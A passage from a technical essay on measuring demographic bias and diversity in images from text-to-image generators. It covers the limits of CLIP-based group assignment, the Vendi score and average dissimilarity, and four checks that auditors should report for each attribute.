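The paper reports no check of how accurate these assignments are. The researchers describe them as a measure of perceived similarity, since a generated person has no self-identified race. But they could have tested the method on portraits left out of the averages, or compared its assignments with human judgements of the generated images.

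The second test matters more, because an image of a person in a hospital or a kitchen looks different from a studio portrait. Suppose the average embeddings for Black and White people have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The average image of a Black person then scores at most 0.05 higher against the Black average than against the White one. If optimisation changed the style of every image enough to reduce that difference by 0.05, about half of the images of Black people could be relabelled White without any change in apparent race.

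*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) tested a related method that used the nearest individual portraits from the same database instead of group averages. It assigned gender correctly for all 160 held-out portraits, but the test was easy because the researchers chose the number of neighbours that maximised accuracy on held-out portraits, and all the images came from one database. They also found that people of the same race and gender formed several clusters in CLIP's embeddings, so a group average can fall between clusters and represent none of them well.

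Other results in *Bias at the End of the Score* support its main conclusion. The researchers also scored sets of matched images already labelled by race and gender, so this test didn't rely on the nearest average. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest. This makes it more likely that the shift towards White faces during optimisation is real, but it doesn't confirm the percentages.

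The researchers considered classifying skin tone instead but decided against it because the estimates were very sensitive to lighting and shading in the generated images, and because skin tone leaves out other features, such as hair texture. The second reason is a good one for not using skin tone as a substitute for race, but an audit of skin tone still has to measure skin tone. Lighting also affects CLIP embeddings, as the results of Hausladen and colleagues show, but the effect is harder to see because no number in the embedding is labelled "lightness".

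### Diversity scores without group labels

Some scores avoid assigning groups altogether. The best known is the *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define from the similarities between all pairs of images in a collection. Put the similarities of n images in a table K, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of K/n. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue measures how much of the embeddings' total squared length lies along one direction. The score is the effective number of different images. It is 1 if all the images are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of 0.

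If two equally varied groups had nothing in common, going from one group to an even mixture of both would double the Vendi score. Real groups of people have a lot in common, so the effect is smaller. The next table shows how much the score increases when only the group shares change. It assumes that two random images have an average cosine of 0.5 in a balanced collection, that gender accounts for 17.5% of the variance and skin tone for 4%, as estimated earlier, and that neither is related to the rest of the variation.

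| Change in the collection | Groups with nothing in common | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 80/20 to 50/50 | 21% | 7% | 3% |
| From one group to 50/50 | 100% | 28% | 9% |

Skin tone barely changes the Vendi score because it contributes only one small eigenvalue among many. A collection could lose most of its dark-skinned people and still get a higher score if its backdrops became modestly more varied. The score also doesn't show which group is underrepresented. If the groups are equally varied, a collection with 80% light-skinned people gets the same score as one with 80% dark-skinned people.

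Centring the embeddings can make the Vendi score even less useful here. If the two groups lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, changing their shares doesn't affect the score, because the eigenvalues depend on how far the images lie from zero along each direction, not on which side.

Average dissimilarity, a simpler score equal to 1 minus the average cosine similarity, also depends on the gap γ. Changing the group split from 80/20 to 50/50 raises the score by 0.18γ, which is 0.063 for gender and 0.014 for skin tone.

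*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such scores on simulated data and Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, and how different the topics were. It advises against average dissimilarity, the most common choice, and found that several others, including the Vendi score, did better. No score responded to only one of these three changes.

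The scores also depended on the encoder. Average dissimilarity detected balance poorly with one encoder and well with another, even though both were designed to capture meaning. With an encoder designed to capture writing style, the scores couldn't measure diversity of meaning. Su and colleagues tested only text, but Friedman and Dieng found a similar dependence with images. When they compared pictures of cats using an ImageNet network, the main directions corresponded to breeds, but when they compared the pixels directly, they corresponded to brightness and colour.

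An auditor can make the Vendi score measure diversity in one attribute by setting similarity to 1 for people in the same group and 0 for people in different groups. With two groups, the score is then 2 for an even split and 1.65 for an 80/20 split, whatever the attribute. But the auditor then needs labels again. *CuRe* (2025) uses a version of this approach for cultural categories, labeling each image by its closest reference image, and names the dependence on that assignment as the main drawback. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) instead tries embeddings that combine the image with text naming the attribute. This could increase the attribute's share of the variance, but an auditor would have to test whether it does for skin tone.

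### What to report for each attribute

A good result for gender doesn't show that the same encoder works for skin tone, so an audit based on similarity should report four checks separately for each attribute.

1. **The similarity gap.** The auditor should also give the averages within and between groups, and the average cosine of random pairs. Readers can then rescale the scores and estimate the attribute's share of the variance. An audit of a generator should include the same figures for matched photographs of real people.
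2. **The standardised separation.** The auditor should measure this on labelled images that weren't used to build the score. For a single balanced collection, 50 control images beat a random sample of 50 only if the separation is above 2.
3. **The error on collections of known make-up.** These collections should contain the kind of images under audit and include lopsided mixes. The auditor should repeat the test with different control sets and report the average error and the spread separately, since either can be large when the other is small.
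4. **The result with a second encoder.** This should be an encoder trained for a different task, such as face recognition if the first was CLIP. The auditor should compare the estimated disparities, not the raw cosines. If they differ by more than sampling error, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because encoders trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes.
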